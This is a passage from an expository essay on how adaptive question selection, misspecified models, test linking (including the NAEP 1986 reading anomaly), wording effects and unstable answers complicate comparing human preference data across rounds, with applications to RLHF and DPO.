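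Liu, Otter and Allenby acknowledged the bias and included an example of it in their essay. Two features have true values of 1 and 2, and the random error in each answer has a standard deviation of 5. The survey first asks about each feature alone. It then asks about the difference between the features if both answers have the same sign, and about their sum otherwise, because that combination is likely to be near zero. When they estimated the values separately for each simulated respondent and averaged the results, they got 1.198 and 2.406, about 20% too high, even though they had kept every answer and used the correct formula.

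### How both sides could be right

The example of the handle and the pocket shows how to reconcile the two positions. The estimates were wrong because the program turned each person's error into a separate estimate before the estimates were averaged. If the analyst instead uses the likelihood for all respondents together to fit one pair of values, the errors of 10 and −10 cancel. The average reported difference is 0 and the direct answers about each feature average 50, so both estimates are 50. The same change would remove the bias from Liu, Otter and Allenby's example when the number of respondents is large.

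Pooling respondents works here only because their tastes are identical. Suppose half of them value the handle at 60 and the pocket at 40, the other half have the reverse values, and nobody makes errors. The program's second question is always about the feature that the person values less, so every direct answer is 40. A pooled analysis would estimate both features at 40, although the true average is 50. Hauser and Toubia found the same effect in a larger simulation with varied tastes, where a pooled analysis put the average feature at 32 points when the true average was 55.

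The analyst can fix this by keeping each person's answers together. Someone who values the pocket at 40 and earlier said the handle was worth 20 more must value the handle at 60. If the answers contain random errors, the analyst needs a model that estimates both each person's tastes and how tastes vary across the population. The likelihood argument then applies again, provided the data still include the early answers.

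In Hauser and Toubia's first simulation, the program used the opening importance ratings to choose questions, but the estimation left them out, according to *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis Technical Appendix*. Danaf and colleagues cite this omission in explaining why earlier studies disagreed. It can't be the whole explanation, because Liu, Otter and Allenby's example has the same upward bias with no data left out. The rest comes from estimating each person's tastes from very few answers.

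Danaf and colleagues therefore ask for consistency rather than freedom from bias. An estimate is consistent if it gets arbitrarily close to the true value as the sample grows, even if it is slightly off in small samples. Consistency is the more useful standard for RLHF, which can draw on hundreds of thousands of choices.

The size of the bias also depends on the rule for choosing questions. Hauser and Toubia cite earlier work that found a bias of 6.6% for the near-tie rule but at most 1% for a rule that aims questions at whatever is most uncertain in the program's estimates. Adaptive questions therefore need not cause much bias, even in small surveys.

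### Training on the latest batch alone

To see what happens when researchers drop early rounds, Danaf and colleagues simulated 10,000 people choosing monthly transport plans. Each person saw 16 menus in turn and could choose one of three plans on each or decline all three. The first two menus were random. For each later menu, a program estimated the person's tastes from all their earlier choices and recommended the three plans out of ten that best fit that estimate.

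The true average value of access to public transport for these people was $100 a month. The table shows the average estimated with and without the two random menus.

| Latest menu included | All menus kept | First two menus dropped |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | $96.0 | $191.1 |
| 4 | $96.4 | $133.1 |
| 8 | $98.3 | $104.1 |
| 16 | $98.5 | $100.1 |

When the analysis kept all the menus, its estimates stayed close to the truth. With the third menu alone, the estimate was nearly twice the true value, because the program had recommended public transport mainly to people who seemed to want it. Adding later menus reduced the error, because each recommendation depended increasingly on choices that were still in the data, but some error remained. The analysis also estimated the general appeal of buying any plan. The true value was −$50, but the estimate was $99 with the third menu alone and −$42 even with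 the last 14 menus together.

Nobody's tastes changed in the simulation. But if the menus were rounds of a study, the estimated value of public transport would be $94 in the first two rounds, where the menus were random, and $191 in the third, so people would seem to value it about twice as much as before.

Whether this can happen in RLHF depends on how much annotators differ and on who receives which pairs. If everyone has the same tastes, training on the latest batch alone wastes data but causes no systematic error, because the answer to a new question depends on the question and the shared tastes, regardless of how the question was chosen. The analysis then needs only the answer terms for the new batch.

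Differences in taste change this. Suppose that half of the annotators choose a detailed response over a brief one 80% of the time, and the other half do so 20% of the time. In the first round everyone judges such a pair, and 50% choose the detailed response. The program then sends a second pair of this kind only to the people who chose detail, and asks the rest about something else. Of those who receive the second pair, 80% belong to the group that likes detail, so the share choosing the detailed response is

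0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%

A reward model trained on the second batch alone would learn that detail wins 68% of the time. Support for detail would seem to have risen 18 points since the first round. Someone who kept both rounds and linked each person's answers could see that the second batch came from people who had already favored detail.

Large RLHF projects mostly adapt to the choices of the whole pool rather than to each annotator. If the company assigns the new pairs at random, a person's tastes don't determine which pairs they see, and the latest batch fairly represents how the current annotators judge the current responses. Ignoring how the questions were chosen is riskier when people choose their own topics, as Anthropic's workers did, or when an assistant adapts to each user and the company then collects that user's ratings. The second case is much like that of the transport recommender.

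For companies with too much data to analyse, Danaf and colleagues suggest estimating the population's tastes from a subset of people but keeping each person's complete history. This is safer than keeping only the recent answers from everyone. Splitting a survey by subject can cause the same problem as splitting it by date. If a survey alternates between urban and suburban trips and adapts its questions to all the answers, analysing each kind of trip separately leaves out answers that influenced the questions.

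### When the answer model is wrong

If an analysis uses the wrong formula for people's answers, its estimates of their tastes depend on which questions they answered. This is true even when the record is complete and the selection terms drop out.

Suppose that an annotator likes longer responses up to a point. If x is the length in hundreds of words, the value of a response to this person is

u(x) = 4x − x²

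This curve rises to a peak at 200 words and then falls. Its slope is 4 − 2x, which is 2 at 100 words, 0 at 200 words and −2 at 300 words. An analyst who doesn't know about the curve assumes that each extra word always adds the same amount, and fits a straight line. In three rounds, the responses get longer:

| Round | Lengths compared | Values to the annotator | Chance of choosing the longer | Slope of fitted line |
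|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 and 150 words | 1.75 and 3.75 | 88% | 2 |
| 2 | 150 and 250 words | 3.75 and 3.75 | 50% | 0 |
| 3 | 250 and 350 words | 3.75 and 1.75 | 12% | −2 |

The chances come from the Bradley–Terry model. The same curve produced all three rounds, but a line fitted to each round separately makes it look as if the person first loved long responses, then became indifferent to them, and finally disliked them.

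An adaptive rule can easily create this sequence. The first fit suggests that longer is always better, so developers train the assistant to write more. If they pool equal numbers of choices from rounds 1 and 2, the longer response has won 69% of the time and the fitted slope is still positive, at about 0.8, so they increase the length again. The third round then appears to contradict the earlier choices. If they pool all three rounds equally, the longer response wins exactly half the time and the slope is 0, as if length made no difference to this annotator.

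A curved formula, u(x) = ax + bx², fits the same choices. For two responses 100 words apart and centred on m hundred words, the difference in value is a + 2bm. Round 1 gives a + 2b = 2 and round 2 gives a + 4b = 0, so a = 4 and b = −1. The predicted difference in round 3 is therefore −2, which matches what happened.

But after two rounds, the analyst couldn't have known that the curve was the right explanation, because a person whose liking for length really had faded from 2 to 0 would have given the same answers. The successful prediction in round 3 favours the curve, because a real change of taste would have followed the same path only by coincidence.

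Reward models are far more flexible than a straight line, so they could learn this curve from suitable data. But the first batch has no data on 300-word responses, so training can produce a curve that fits the responses in the batch and is wrong for anything longer.

Research on language models has also found that results depend on which pairs people compare. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) studies direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on people's choices without a separate reward model. In one small example, three responses have true values of 1, 2 and 0, and the model has only one adjustable number, so it can't represent every possible ranking. With ten comparisons of each pair, DPO improved the model's average response. With the same true values but a different mix of comparisons, it ranked the best response last, with a probability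 of 21%, and the average response got worse.

This is a toy example, and real language models have billions of adjustable numbers. But *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) reaches a related conclusion through a more general analysis that doesn't assume the Bradley–Terry model is correct. It shows that DPO makes a response more likely where that response is more common among the chosen responses than among the rejected ones. How often a response is chosen depends partly on which responses it is compared with, so changing the comparisons can change what the model learns.

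### Do adaptive questions learn more?

People accept these complications because adaptive questioning is supposed to require fewer answers. Computer scientists call this approach active learning. A program repeatedly picks the question it predicts will be most informative. In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) tested how well it works when people's moral preferences are unstable, noisy or more complicated than the program assumes. One of their motivating examples is choosing which of two patients should receive a kidney, given features such as each patient's age or years on the waiting list.

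They compared three ways of choosing the next pair. The simplest picked pairs at random. Another picked the pair closest to a tie under the current estimates, much like the product surveys that Hauser and Toubia criticised. A Bayesian method, similar to Fukuda and Inoue's, picked the pair whose answer should most reduce uncertainty about the person's preferences. After each answer, the program fitted one weight per feature to all the answers so far.

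Keswani and colleagues simulated 50 respondents for each setting. Most of them scored a patient by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding up the results. The respondents answered between 5 and 50 questions, and the researchers then checked how many of 1,000 new choices the fitted weights predicted correctly.

#### Changing preferences

In one set of simulations, each person's weights changed once, after 10, 20 or 30 questions. Some people switched to judging by a single feature, either the one they had cared about most or one picked at random. Others went from one feature to many, and some switched to entirely new weights. Before the change, both active methods always predicted choices better than random questions did.

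Results after the change depended on the number of features and when the change came. With five features, the Bayesian method recovered well. When people began judging by their top feature alone after 10 questions, it overtook random questions within another 10, and even when they switched to entirely new weights, it did so within 20. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 questions, both active methods often did no better than random questions for the rest of the survey, and sometimes did worse. They were still choosing questions that would have revealed the person's old preferences.

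All three methods also fitted a single set of weights to answers from before and after the change, which blended two sets of preferences. Choosing questions at random doesn't prevent that. Keswani and colleagues suggest ignoring some of the early answers or giving them less weight if a researcher expects early preferences to be unstable.

In some studies, this advice conflicts with the need to keep all the data. If the analyst is estimating one person's preferences separately, dropping old answers mainly reduces precision. If the analyst is estimating how preferences vary across a population, it can produce the kind of error that Danaf and colleagues found when they dropped the first menus. In that case, it is better to keep every answer and let θ change over time. The rule for choosing questions still drops out of the likelihood, since it uses only recorded answers. The analyst then has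 to specify how tastes might change, and a wrong guess brings back the problem of the straight line and the curve.

#### Wrong models and noisy answers

Keswani and colleagues also simulated people whose judgments didn't fit the program's formula. Some followed a short series of if-then rules, such as giving priority to anyone over a certain age. For others, the importance of one feature depended on another. For example, a patient's dependants might count for more if the patient is young. A third group used information that the program didn't have. Active learning kept an advantage when judgments departed only slightly from the formula, for example when only a few features interacted. As the departures grew, every method became less accurate and the advantage mostly disappeared. For people who followed if-then rules, the Bayesian method was slightly better than random questions when there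 were many features, but neither active method helped when there were few.

The effect of noise depended on where it came from. If people had stable weights but sometimes made mistakes when comparing two patients, the Bayesian method did better than random questions even when mistakes were frequent. At one fairly high noise level, it began to do better after only 20 questions. The near-tie method lost its advantage as noise increased, presumably because mistakes are most likely on close calls. If people's weights varied from one question to the next, neither active method did much better than random questions, at nearly every level of variation.

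These simulations don't show how often real people behave in each way, although Keswani and colleagues chose the scenarios partly because an earlier kidney study had found that many participants' weights varied between daily sessions. In practice, active learning is most useful when researchers already know a good deal about the form of people's preferences, and a study testing whether values are stable has little basis for assuming that they are.

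For language models, the savings may be small anyway. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) tested active selection in online DPO, where the model keeps writing new responses and learning from new judgments. The method chose the prompts the model was most uncertain about, then filtered the response pairs by the difference in their reward scores. It gave little or no benefit over random sampling, and results were similar across several AI judges. The paper's explanation is that modern models have already learned a lot in earlier training and write varied responses, so a random sample is informative enough. The experiments covered only one active method and models with up to 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

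If that result holds for larger models and human judges, developers could choose at least some of their pairs at random without losing much. Those pairs would also be easier to analyse, because annotators' earlier answers would not have influenced which of the available pairs they saw. Random selection removes the bias that comes from matching questions to people, but this month's responses still differ from last month's, so developers would still need a way to compare answers about different responses.

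## How can answers to different questions be put on one scale?

Educational testers have worked on this problem for decades, because they can't reuse exam questions forever. Questions leak, and school subjects change. Their solution, called linking, is to place results from different sets of questions on one scale.

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which has tested national samples of US students since 1969, began without a common scale. Its founders wanted something like an opinion poll that would report how many students answered each question correctly. Haertel (2016), in *Future of NAEP Long-Term Trend Assessments*, explains that this made changes over time hard to follow because the organisers published some of the questions after each early assessment and replaced them with new ones. The average percentage correct for a topic therefore came from a different set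 of questions each time, and a rise could mean either better students or easier questions.

### Anchor items

Item response theory separates students from questions by placing both on the same scale. A common version gives the chance of a correct answer as

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the student's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates weaker students from stronger ones. A student whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If a = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry formula with a student and a question in place of the two responses.

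Only the difference between θ and b matters, so testers have to choose where zero is. They often set the average ability to 0. But if they do this separately for students tested in two different years, both groups average 0 and the scores don't show any improvement in the average.

Testers can compare results from different years by using anchor items, which are questions repeated unchanged. Suppose the anchors have an average difficulty of 0 in the first year's analysis and −0.4 in the second year's. The questions are the same, so the testers conclude that the second group of students is better by 0.4. Adding 0.4 to all of the second year's abilities and difficulties puts the two years on one scale.

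Anchor questions can put different tests on one scale only if they are as hard as they used to be. If one of five anchors has leaked, it might appear 2.4 points easier while the other four appear 0.4 points easier. The average shift is then 0.8 points, so students seem to have improved twice as much as they did. Stedman (2009) notes in *The NAEP Long-Term Trend Assessment* that students in the 1970s did score higher on NAEP questions that the organisers had already published. In Florida, the share of third-graders who counted as proficient readers rose and then dropped, and Buros, a US centre for research on testing, thought the most likely cause was the use of anchor questions in the 2006 test.

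Anchors can also change without a leak. Schools teach topics in different orders, so a question may be easier in one term than another, as NWEA's *MAP Growth Item Parameter Drift* (2021) explains. Testers therefore compare the anchors with each other. According to Haertel, NAEP's staff found in 1994 that three of 195 reading questions seemed to work differently than before, so they re-estimated the difficulty of those three as if they were new.

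This check relies on most anchors being sound. If four of the five anchors had leaked, the secure one would look like the outlier, and the testers might discard it.

### Why adaptive tests can compare people

In a computerised adaptive test, two students may get entirely different questions. The program gives harder questions to students who are doing well and easier ones to those who are struggling, so everyone may get about half their answers right. Their scores can still be compared because the test-makers have already estimated the difficulty of every question on a common scale.

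For example, a student who gets half the questions right at difficulty 1 has an estimated ability of 1, and one who gets half right at difficulty −1 has an estimated ability of −1. A third who gets 73% right at difficulty 0 has the same estimated ability as the first, assuming a = 1. The analysis can ignore how the program picked the questions, for the reasons given earlier, but it must include their difficulties.

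Answers to questions about values are harder to put on one scale than answers to exam questions. An exam question has a correct answer that doesn't depend on what students think of it. If more students get it right, the testers can look for a leak or a change in teaching. When annotators choose between a cautious reply and a blunt one, neither choice is wrong, and the choices are the only evidence of how the replies score. The usual Bradley–Terry model also has no separate parameter for the annotator, so its scores reflect both what the replies are like and what the annotators want.

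Exam testers assume that the anchor questions stay the same so that they can measure a change in students. AI developers who repeat a pair of replies to link two rounds assume that people's view of that pair stays the same so that they can measure the replies. But someone studying values wants to know whether people's views have changed. They can't learn this from the repeated pair if they have already assumed that views of it stayed the same in order to link the rounds.

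A single scale also has to combine the several dimensions of values. If the first round compares replies that differ in caution and the second compares replies that differ in humour, a comparison shared by both rounds would determine how much humour counts as equal to a given amount of caution. Another shared comparison, or another group of annotators, might give a different amount.

Test-makers have faced a milder version of this criticism. When NAEP adopted item response theory in the 1980s, two critics called its single reading scale "a fiction", according to Stedman. But several studies found that the models worked reasonably well, and some NAEP reports showed similar trends in scale scores and percentages correct. A scale can be useful even if it leaves out some detail, but for values, researchers have to check this for each set of questions, because people who agree about caution may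 disagree about humour.

### Linking two rounds of AI feedback

In the Bradley–Terry model, the order of responses from different rounds can be undecided if no comparisons link them. Suppose that annotators in the first round compare responses A and B and choose A 73% of the time, so A scores one point above B. In the second round, they compare two new responses, C and D, and choose C 73% of the time. C scores one point above D, but these comparisons don't determine where C and D rank relative to A and B.

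A comparison of C with B supplies the connection. The table sets B to 0 and shows three possible results.

| Share choosing C over B | A | B | C | D | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 88% | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | C first, then A and D tied, then B |
| 62% | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | A, C, B, D |
| 27% | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | A, B, C, D |

In the middle row, C is half a point above B. C won its round by the same margin as A won the earlier round, but C ranks below A because it faced a weaker opponent. A developer who looked only at the winners' percentages would think A and C were equally good.

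The link also has to be precise. If 100 annotators compare C with B and 62 choose C, the 95% margin of error on the half-point gap is about 0.4 points. More choices between A and B, or between C and D, wouldn't reduce it, however many the developer collected. To bring it down to 0.1, the developer would need about 1,600 comparisons of C with B.

A second shared comparison can test whether one scale fits. In the middle row, A is 1.5 points above D, so annotators should choose A over D 82% of the time. If they choose it only 60% of the time, one scale doesn't fit, perhaps because the pairs differ in several qualities that don't reduce to one score, or because tastes have changed since the first round. Asking the second-round annotators to compare A with B again would help distinguish these explanations. If A is now only 0.2 points above B, then C, at 0.5, ranks above A for the current annotators.

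A reward model can score all four responses even if no comparison connects A and B to C and D, because it learns from their text. It might learn from A and B that annotators like clear explanations, then score C and D partly by their clarity. These scores are predictions about comparisons that nobody has made. The results from Meta's chat characters showed that such predictions can be poor when the responses are new. The unchanged model in RSI Arena provided a more direct link between comparisons.

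### The 1986 reading anomaly

Even identical questions can fail as anchors if their surroundings change. In 1986, NAEP's results suggested that the reading ability of American 17-year-olds had fallen by about two years' worth of growth since 1984. Nine-year-olds' scores had also fallen, but by less, while 13-year-olds' scores had risen slightly.

The Educational Testing Service (ETS), which had taken over NAEP in 1983, did not believe the results. Archie Lapointe, NAEP's executive director, said that if the drops were real, "the whole world would have recognized that we have a reading problem". *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts* (Rothman, 1988) reported that officials asked test publishers and state testing offices whether other tests had found similar declines. None had. Results in the other subjects NAEP tested also looked normal. ETS postponed its report on reading trends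 and began looking for the cause.

The investigators considered the sampling, the statistics, the kinds of question in the test, and whether the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger on one of the testing days had upset some students. In a technical report, *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly*, Beaton, Ferris and colleagues (1988) ruled out errors in sampling, scaling and quality control. They could not rule out the many changes to the assessment, and they concluded that the existing data could not show how large the effects of those changes were, because the students and the test had changed at the same time and nobody had given the old test to the new students.

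Meanwhile, the US Education Department had appointed an outside panel of 15 experts, chaired by Haertel. The panel found that the gap between strong and weak readers was much wider in 1986 than in 1984. Students had also taken the 1986 test 22 days earlier in the year and had to answer more questions about their background. Rothman (1988), in *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design*, reported that most of the panel blamed changes like these, which might have hurt weaker students most. They also thought the 1984 scores might have been unusually high, because tougher graduation requirements could have caused more 17-year-olds to drop out that year, raising the average of those who stayed.

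One member, the Harvard reading researcher Jeanne Chall, disagreed. She argued that the declines were real and blamed changes in teaching, including a move away from phonics in the early grades. Haertel replied that curricula don't change fast enough to explain such a fall in two years.

More analysis of the same data was unlikely to settle this, so ETS collected new data. In 1988 it gave students both the 1984 and 1986 versions of the test. This kind of comparison is called a bridge study. If comparable groups take the two versions at the same time, any difference in their scores beyond chance must come from the versions.

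Some made-up numbers show how a bridge study corrects the trend. Suppose students in 1988 averaged 290 on the 1984 version and 280 on the 1986 version. The newer version would then lower scores by 10 points. If the original results had shown a 12-point fall between 1984 and 1986, 10 points would be due to the change in the test and 2 to a change in how well students performed. This assumes that the newer version lowered scores by the same amount in 1986 as in 1988.

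ETS published its analysis in *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment* (Zwick, Beaton and colleagues, 1990). Rothman (1990), in *'Anomaly' in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed*, reported the researchers' conclusion that reading proficiency had probably declined slightly at all three ages between 1984 and 1986 and had returned to its 1984 level by 1988. The correction reversed the direction of the change for 13-year-olds, who had at first seemed to improve. NCES's *Student proficiency in reading, by percentile and age* lists official averages for 17-year-olds of 288.8 in 1984 and 290.1 in 1988, but has no column for 1986.

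The most likely cause was that students saw the 1984 questions in a different context in 1986. Haertel's history describes changes in the questions' positions in the test booklets and effects of one question on another. A question near the end of a booklet, for example, may seem harder because students are tired or short of time. ETS never determined exactly how much each change contributed, and NAEP continued to withhold the 1986 results. But the re-test is strong evidence against a collapse in reading. If Chall were right about the whole fall, 17-year-olds would have lost about two years of growth by 1986 and regained it by 1988.

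Zwick and colleagues summed up their advice as "When measuring change, do not change the measure." They also proposed that NAEP use new questions to track long-term trends only after including them in two consecutive assessments. The first assessment would provide a baseline for each question in its new setting, and the second would show how students' answers had changed from it.

### Linking after 1986

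NAEP now groups questions into blocks that always appear together, according to NAEP's *Context Effects* (2008). NAEP treats its estimate of a question's difficulty as valid only for the setting in which students answered it. Where possible, it also links tests through comparable groups of students rather than shared questions. If random halves of a population each take a different test, their abilities should be about the same, so differences in the results can be used to convert one set of scores into the other.

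One simple method, which the National Academies call linear equating, matches the average and the spread of the scores. Suppose the average is 50 on one test and 60 on the other, with standard deviations of 10 and 20. A score of 55 on the first test is half a standard deviation above the average, so it corresponds to 70 on the second.

The main weakness of this calculation is that matching the scores does not show that the tests measure the same thing. It would work equally well for a reading test and a swimming test. *Intuitive test theory* (Braun and Mislevy, 2004) lists among common misconceptions the idea that "a little equating magic" can make any two tests interchangeable.

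Keeping the measure fixed can also leave it out of date. *NAEP Framework and Trend Considerations* (2022) describes the conflict between comparing results over time and testing what schools currently teach. The goals for NAEP's first mathematics test, published in 1970, included using a slide rule. Ho, an educational measurement researcher, considers this conflict unavoidable because what students learn is always changing.

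NAEP's organisers have kept or replaced its scales depending on how much the tests changed. In 2004 they stopped using tape recordings to pace students through the long-term reading and mathematics tests, removed "I don't know" as an answer option and updated some of the material. They ran the old and new procedures side by side, found a difference of only a few points, and kept the scale. In the early 1990s, the main reading and mathematics tests had changed so much that the organisers started new scales and trend lines.

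When questions are revised gradually, each assessment can share many questions with the one before it, but errors build up as more assessments are linked. If each link has an independent standard error of 0.05 points, ten links have a combined standard error of about 0.16. If every link is off by 0.05 in the same direction, the total error is 0.5. An AI company that links each week's responses only to the previous week's could therefore miss a slow change over several months. Comparing later responses directly with those from the first week would reveal the accumulated error, provided that annotators' tastes had stayed the same.

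The problem of context also applies to AI feedback, since annotators used to good responses may judge mediocre ones differently. When annotators see an anchor pair from an early round again, it should therefore appear among similar material. Putting it in a batch from a much better model would change its context, even though the responses in the pair stay the same.

### Changes in wording

Researchers can measure the effect of a new wording by giving the old and new versions to random groups at the same time. Bit by Bit's *Measurement* describes an experiment by the survey researchers Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser. One version asked people whether they agreed that individuals were more to blame than social conditions for crime and lawlessness. The other asked whether they agreed that social conditions were more to blame. People tended to agree with whichever statement they saw, so about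 60% blamed individuals in the first version and about 60% blamed social conditions in the second.

If a pollster had asked one version of the question in the first round and the other in the second, public opinion would have seemed to reverse. Asking both versions in the same round shows that the wording changed the share blaming individuals from about 60% to 40%.

The usual method is to convert percentages to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), the scale used in the formulas above, because adding 20 points to every later result would turn 90% into 110%. On the log-odds scale, the first version's 60% is 0.41 and the second version's 40% is −0.41, so the wording effect is 0.81. If support on the first version later rose to 80%, or 1.39, the second version should give 0.58, or 64%, a gap of 16 points rather than 20.

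Even this correction assumes that the wording effect stays constant on the log-odds scale. The effect could change if people become more wary of agreeing, or if one of the phrases takes on new associations. A pollster who suspects such a change should run both versions again.

Some wording effects also reveal what people value. Americans support spending on "aid to the poor" much more than spending on "welfare". Adjusting the answers to one question to match the other would hide a difference that may matter to a policymaker.

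### Same wording, different meaning

Linking by anchors assumes measurement invariance. This means that people with the same underlying opinion or ability have the same chance of giving each answer, whichever round they are in:

P(answer | θ, round 1) = P(answer | θ, round 2)

In 1976, Robert Golembiewski and colleagues, who studied attempts to change organisations, named three kinds of change that can lie behind a new answer. Suppose employees rate how far their manager involves them in decisions, before and after a training course. Alpha change is real change on a stable scale. The manager involves them more, and the rating rises from 3 to 4. Beta change is recalibration, as in the earlier example of the patient with back pain. The manager behaves as before, but the course has shown the employees what much fuller involvement looks like, so they lower the rating to 2. Gamma change is reconceptualisation.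 The employees used to think involvement meant the manager asking for their opinion, and now they think it means having a vote.

In the formula, alpha change affects θ, while beta change affects b, the point at which people begin to give a particular answer. Gamma change alters what θ measures.

Statistical tests look for these changes by comparing several questions. If one question shifts relative to the others, its b has probably changed. If answers to different questions used to be correlated and no longer are, people may have redefined the concept. Such tests can't detect a beta change that affects every question equally, because a change in θ would explain the answers equally well. For example, with θ = 1, b = 0 and a = 1, the chance of agreeing is 73%, and it drops to 62% whether θ falls to 0.5 or b rises to 0.5.

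The political scientist George Bishop objects broadly to opinion trends because the meaning of a question can shift between polls. Mockabee and Bishop (2011), in *Comparability of Measurement in Public Opinion Polls*, ask what Americans mean when they say they approve of how a president is "handling the economy". Pollsters would refuse to add the words "such as unemployment" halfway through a series, because people might read the question differently. But a wave of news about unemployment could have the same effect without any change in wording. Mockabee and Bishop argue that if adding the words makes the results incomparable, so does the news. A larger sample would not help, because the news may push everyone's interpretation in the same direction.

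One of Bishop's examples is a question about keeping soldiers overseas to help countries opposed to communism, which the American National Election Study asked between 1956 and 1973. The war in Vietnam escalated during that period, so people may have had very different deployments in mind at different times. Support could fall even if people's views of any particular deployment stayed the same.

Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro, who argue that public opinion is largely rational, call this problem "shifting referents". They accept that such fluctuations needn't reflect real changes in policy preferences, but they still rely on trends from identically worded questions. Schuman and Jacqueline Scott advise researchers to give up on measuring preferences in absolute terms and to study changes over time and differences between groups instead.

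Mockabee and Bishop answer that these comparisons also require the question to keep its meaning. That requirement is too strong for some comparisons between groups. Suppose support falls from 60% to 50% in one group and from 60% to 30% in another. If a new reading of the question lowered support by 10 points in both, the groups have still diverged by 20 points. But if the news changed how only the second group reads the question, the divergence may not be real. Schuman and Scott's approach therefore still requires an assumption about the question's meaning, though a weaker one than absolute measurement requires.

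To study how much this matters in a particular series, Mockabee and Bishop recommend Schuman's method of random probes, in which interviewers ask some respondents an open question about what they had in mind when they answered. If the share thinking of unemployment rises from 20% to 60%, the question's meaning has changed for many people. If it stays at 20%, researchers have more reason to trust the trend.

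Another remedy is the anchoring vignette, a short description of a fictional person whom respondents rate on the same scale as themselves. If the back-pain patient had also rated a description of someone else's pain on both occasions, and that rating had also dropped by two points, this would suggest that the patient's scale had shifted rather than the pain. The method assumes that the patient understands the description the same way both times and judges other people's pain by the same standard as their own.

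### AI-led interviews

AI-led interviews in 2025 and 2026 have made it possible to interview large numbers of people with questions that differ from person to person. In December 2025, for example, Anthropic reported that its model Claude had interviewed 1,250 professionals about their use of AI at work. An AI interviewer follows a general plan but bases its follow-up questions on each person's answers, so one respondent may spend ten minutes on job security and another on the quality of AI-written text.

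An interview whose questions change between rounds resembles an adaptive test, but without a set of questions of known difficulty. The interviewer may write a follow-up for only one respondent, so researchers can't estimate how readily other people would agree with it. If one respondent expresses worry after a question about layoffs and another expresses none after a question about saving time, the difference may come from the questions.

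Researchers often turn the transcripts into numbers by having people or an AI model rate them on a fixed scale, such as how worried each respondent is. The ratings are comparable as judgments of what people said, but they don't correct for differences in what the interviewer asked. If the researchers switch to a newer rating model in the next round, they can have it rate the old transcripts too, which links the two rating models but not the old and new interviewers.

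Comparable groups of respondents can link answers to different questions. If researchers randomly assign people in the same month to the old interviewer or the new one, the difference in average ratings estimates the effect of changing interviewers. NAEP's bridge studies use this kind of comparison. It works for group averages, but it won't show whether one person is more worried than another who answered different questions.

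Asking everyone a few identically worded questions would allow closer comparisons between people, but as 1986 showed, it matters where in the interview those questions come. At the start, before the interviewer begins to adapt, everyone answers them in the same context. By the end, each respondent has had a different conversation, and someone who has just spent ten minutes discussing layoffs may sound more worried than usual.

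## Do people have stable values for the rounds to find?

Comparing rounds can reveal changed values only if people usually answer the same way when nothing relevant has changed. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) measured how often this happens by asking people the same moral questions up to ten times in two weeks.

### The same kidney choices in ten sessions

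Participants read short profiles of two patients and chose which should receive the only available kidney. In the larger of two studies, the profiles gave the years of life each patient would gain, how many elderly people depended on them, their time on the waiting list, the hours they could work after the transplant and their level of obesity. Each session had 60 choices. Most pairs were new, but six came back in every session, twice each in the larger study. Boerstler and colleagues shuffled the order of the patients and features to make the repeats harder to notice.

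The first study had 30 participants and the second had 82. The analysis included only those who gave at least 300 answers, 19 in the first study and 52 in the second. It measured response stability, which is the share of a pair's repetitions on which a person gave their most frequent answer. Someone who picked the same patient eight times out of ten was 80% stable on that pair.

In the larger study, three of the repeated pairs were uncontroversial, with over 99% of choices going to the same patient. Stability on these averaged between 99.0% and 99.6%. The other three pairs divided the participants, and stability on them averaged 85.8%, 86.4% and 87.9%. Individual stability on the controversial pairs ranged from 50% to 100%, and only five of the 52 people never switched on any of the six pairs. The measure slightly overstates stability. Someone who tossed a coin every time would average about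 59% over 20 repetitions, because chance seldom produces an exact ten–ten split.

Carelessness explains little of the switching. Participants saw a confirmation window after each choice and went back less than 2% of the time. They also took longer when they departed from their usual choice, averaging 13.7 seconds on one controversial pair, compared with 9.1 seconds for the usual answer. The number of differences between the patients didn't seem to matter much either, since one uncontroversial pair differed on all five features and still had 99% stability.

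Close calls are a better explanation. Boerstler and colleagues used each person's choices to estimate how much weight that person gave to each feature, then used the weights to score the patients. On the controversial pairs, answers tended to be less stable when the two scores were closer (a rank correlation of 0.54). Part of this link is circular, because the repeated pairs made up a fifth of the choices used to estimate the weights, and switching answers on a pair pulls the estimated scores for those two patients together.

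### The noise floor

Suppose that a person gives their usual answer to a question 86% of the time, independently on each occasion. Two of their answers match if both are the usual one or both are the unusual one:

P(match) = 0.86² + 0.14² ≈ 0.76

The person will therefore contradict themselves about 24% of the time when asked the same question twice, even if their values haven't changed. This is the noise floor for a two-round study, so if that share of such people switch sides between rounds, there is no evidence yet that anyone has changed their mind.

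A group's floor also depends on how much stability varies between people. If half the group is 100% stable and the other half 72%, average stability is still 86%. The first half never switches and the second half switches on 40% of repeats, so the overall rate is 20%. Boerstler and colleagues found about this much variation between people, so 20% is a better estimate for their participants than 24%.

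The minimum rate at which people contradict themselves changes with the stimuli, because people choose less consistently between options with closer scores. In the Bradley–Terry model, choosing A over B 86% of the time corresponds to a score gap of 1.8, and choosing A 99% of the time corresponds to a gap of 4.6. In the earlier example of an improving AI model, the later responses were only 0.2 points apart, so an annotator who saw such a pair twice would contradict themselves about half the time.

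Group totals are much steadier than individual answers because switches in opposite directions cancel out. If 60% of people usually choose A and everyone is 86% stable, the share choosing A in any round is

0.6 × 0.86 + 0.4 × 0.14 ≈ 57%

Noise pulls the total towards 50%, but by the same amount in each round. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which built a benchmark from people's judgments of advertising in AI responses, repeatedly split those judgments into random halves and estimated the preferences in each half. The two sets of estimates agreed closely, with a reliability of about 0.97. Both halves came from the same period of data collection, so this figure does not show whether the aggregate preferences would stay the same over time.

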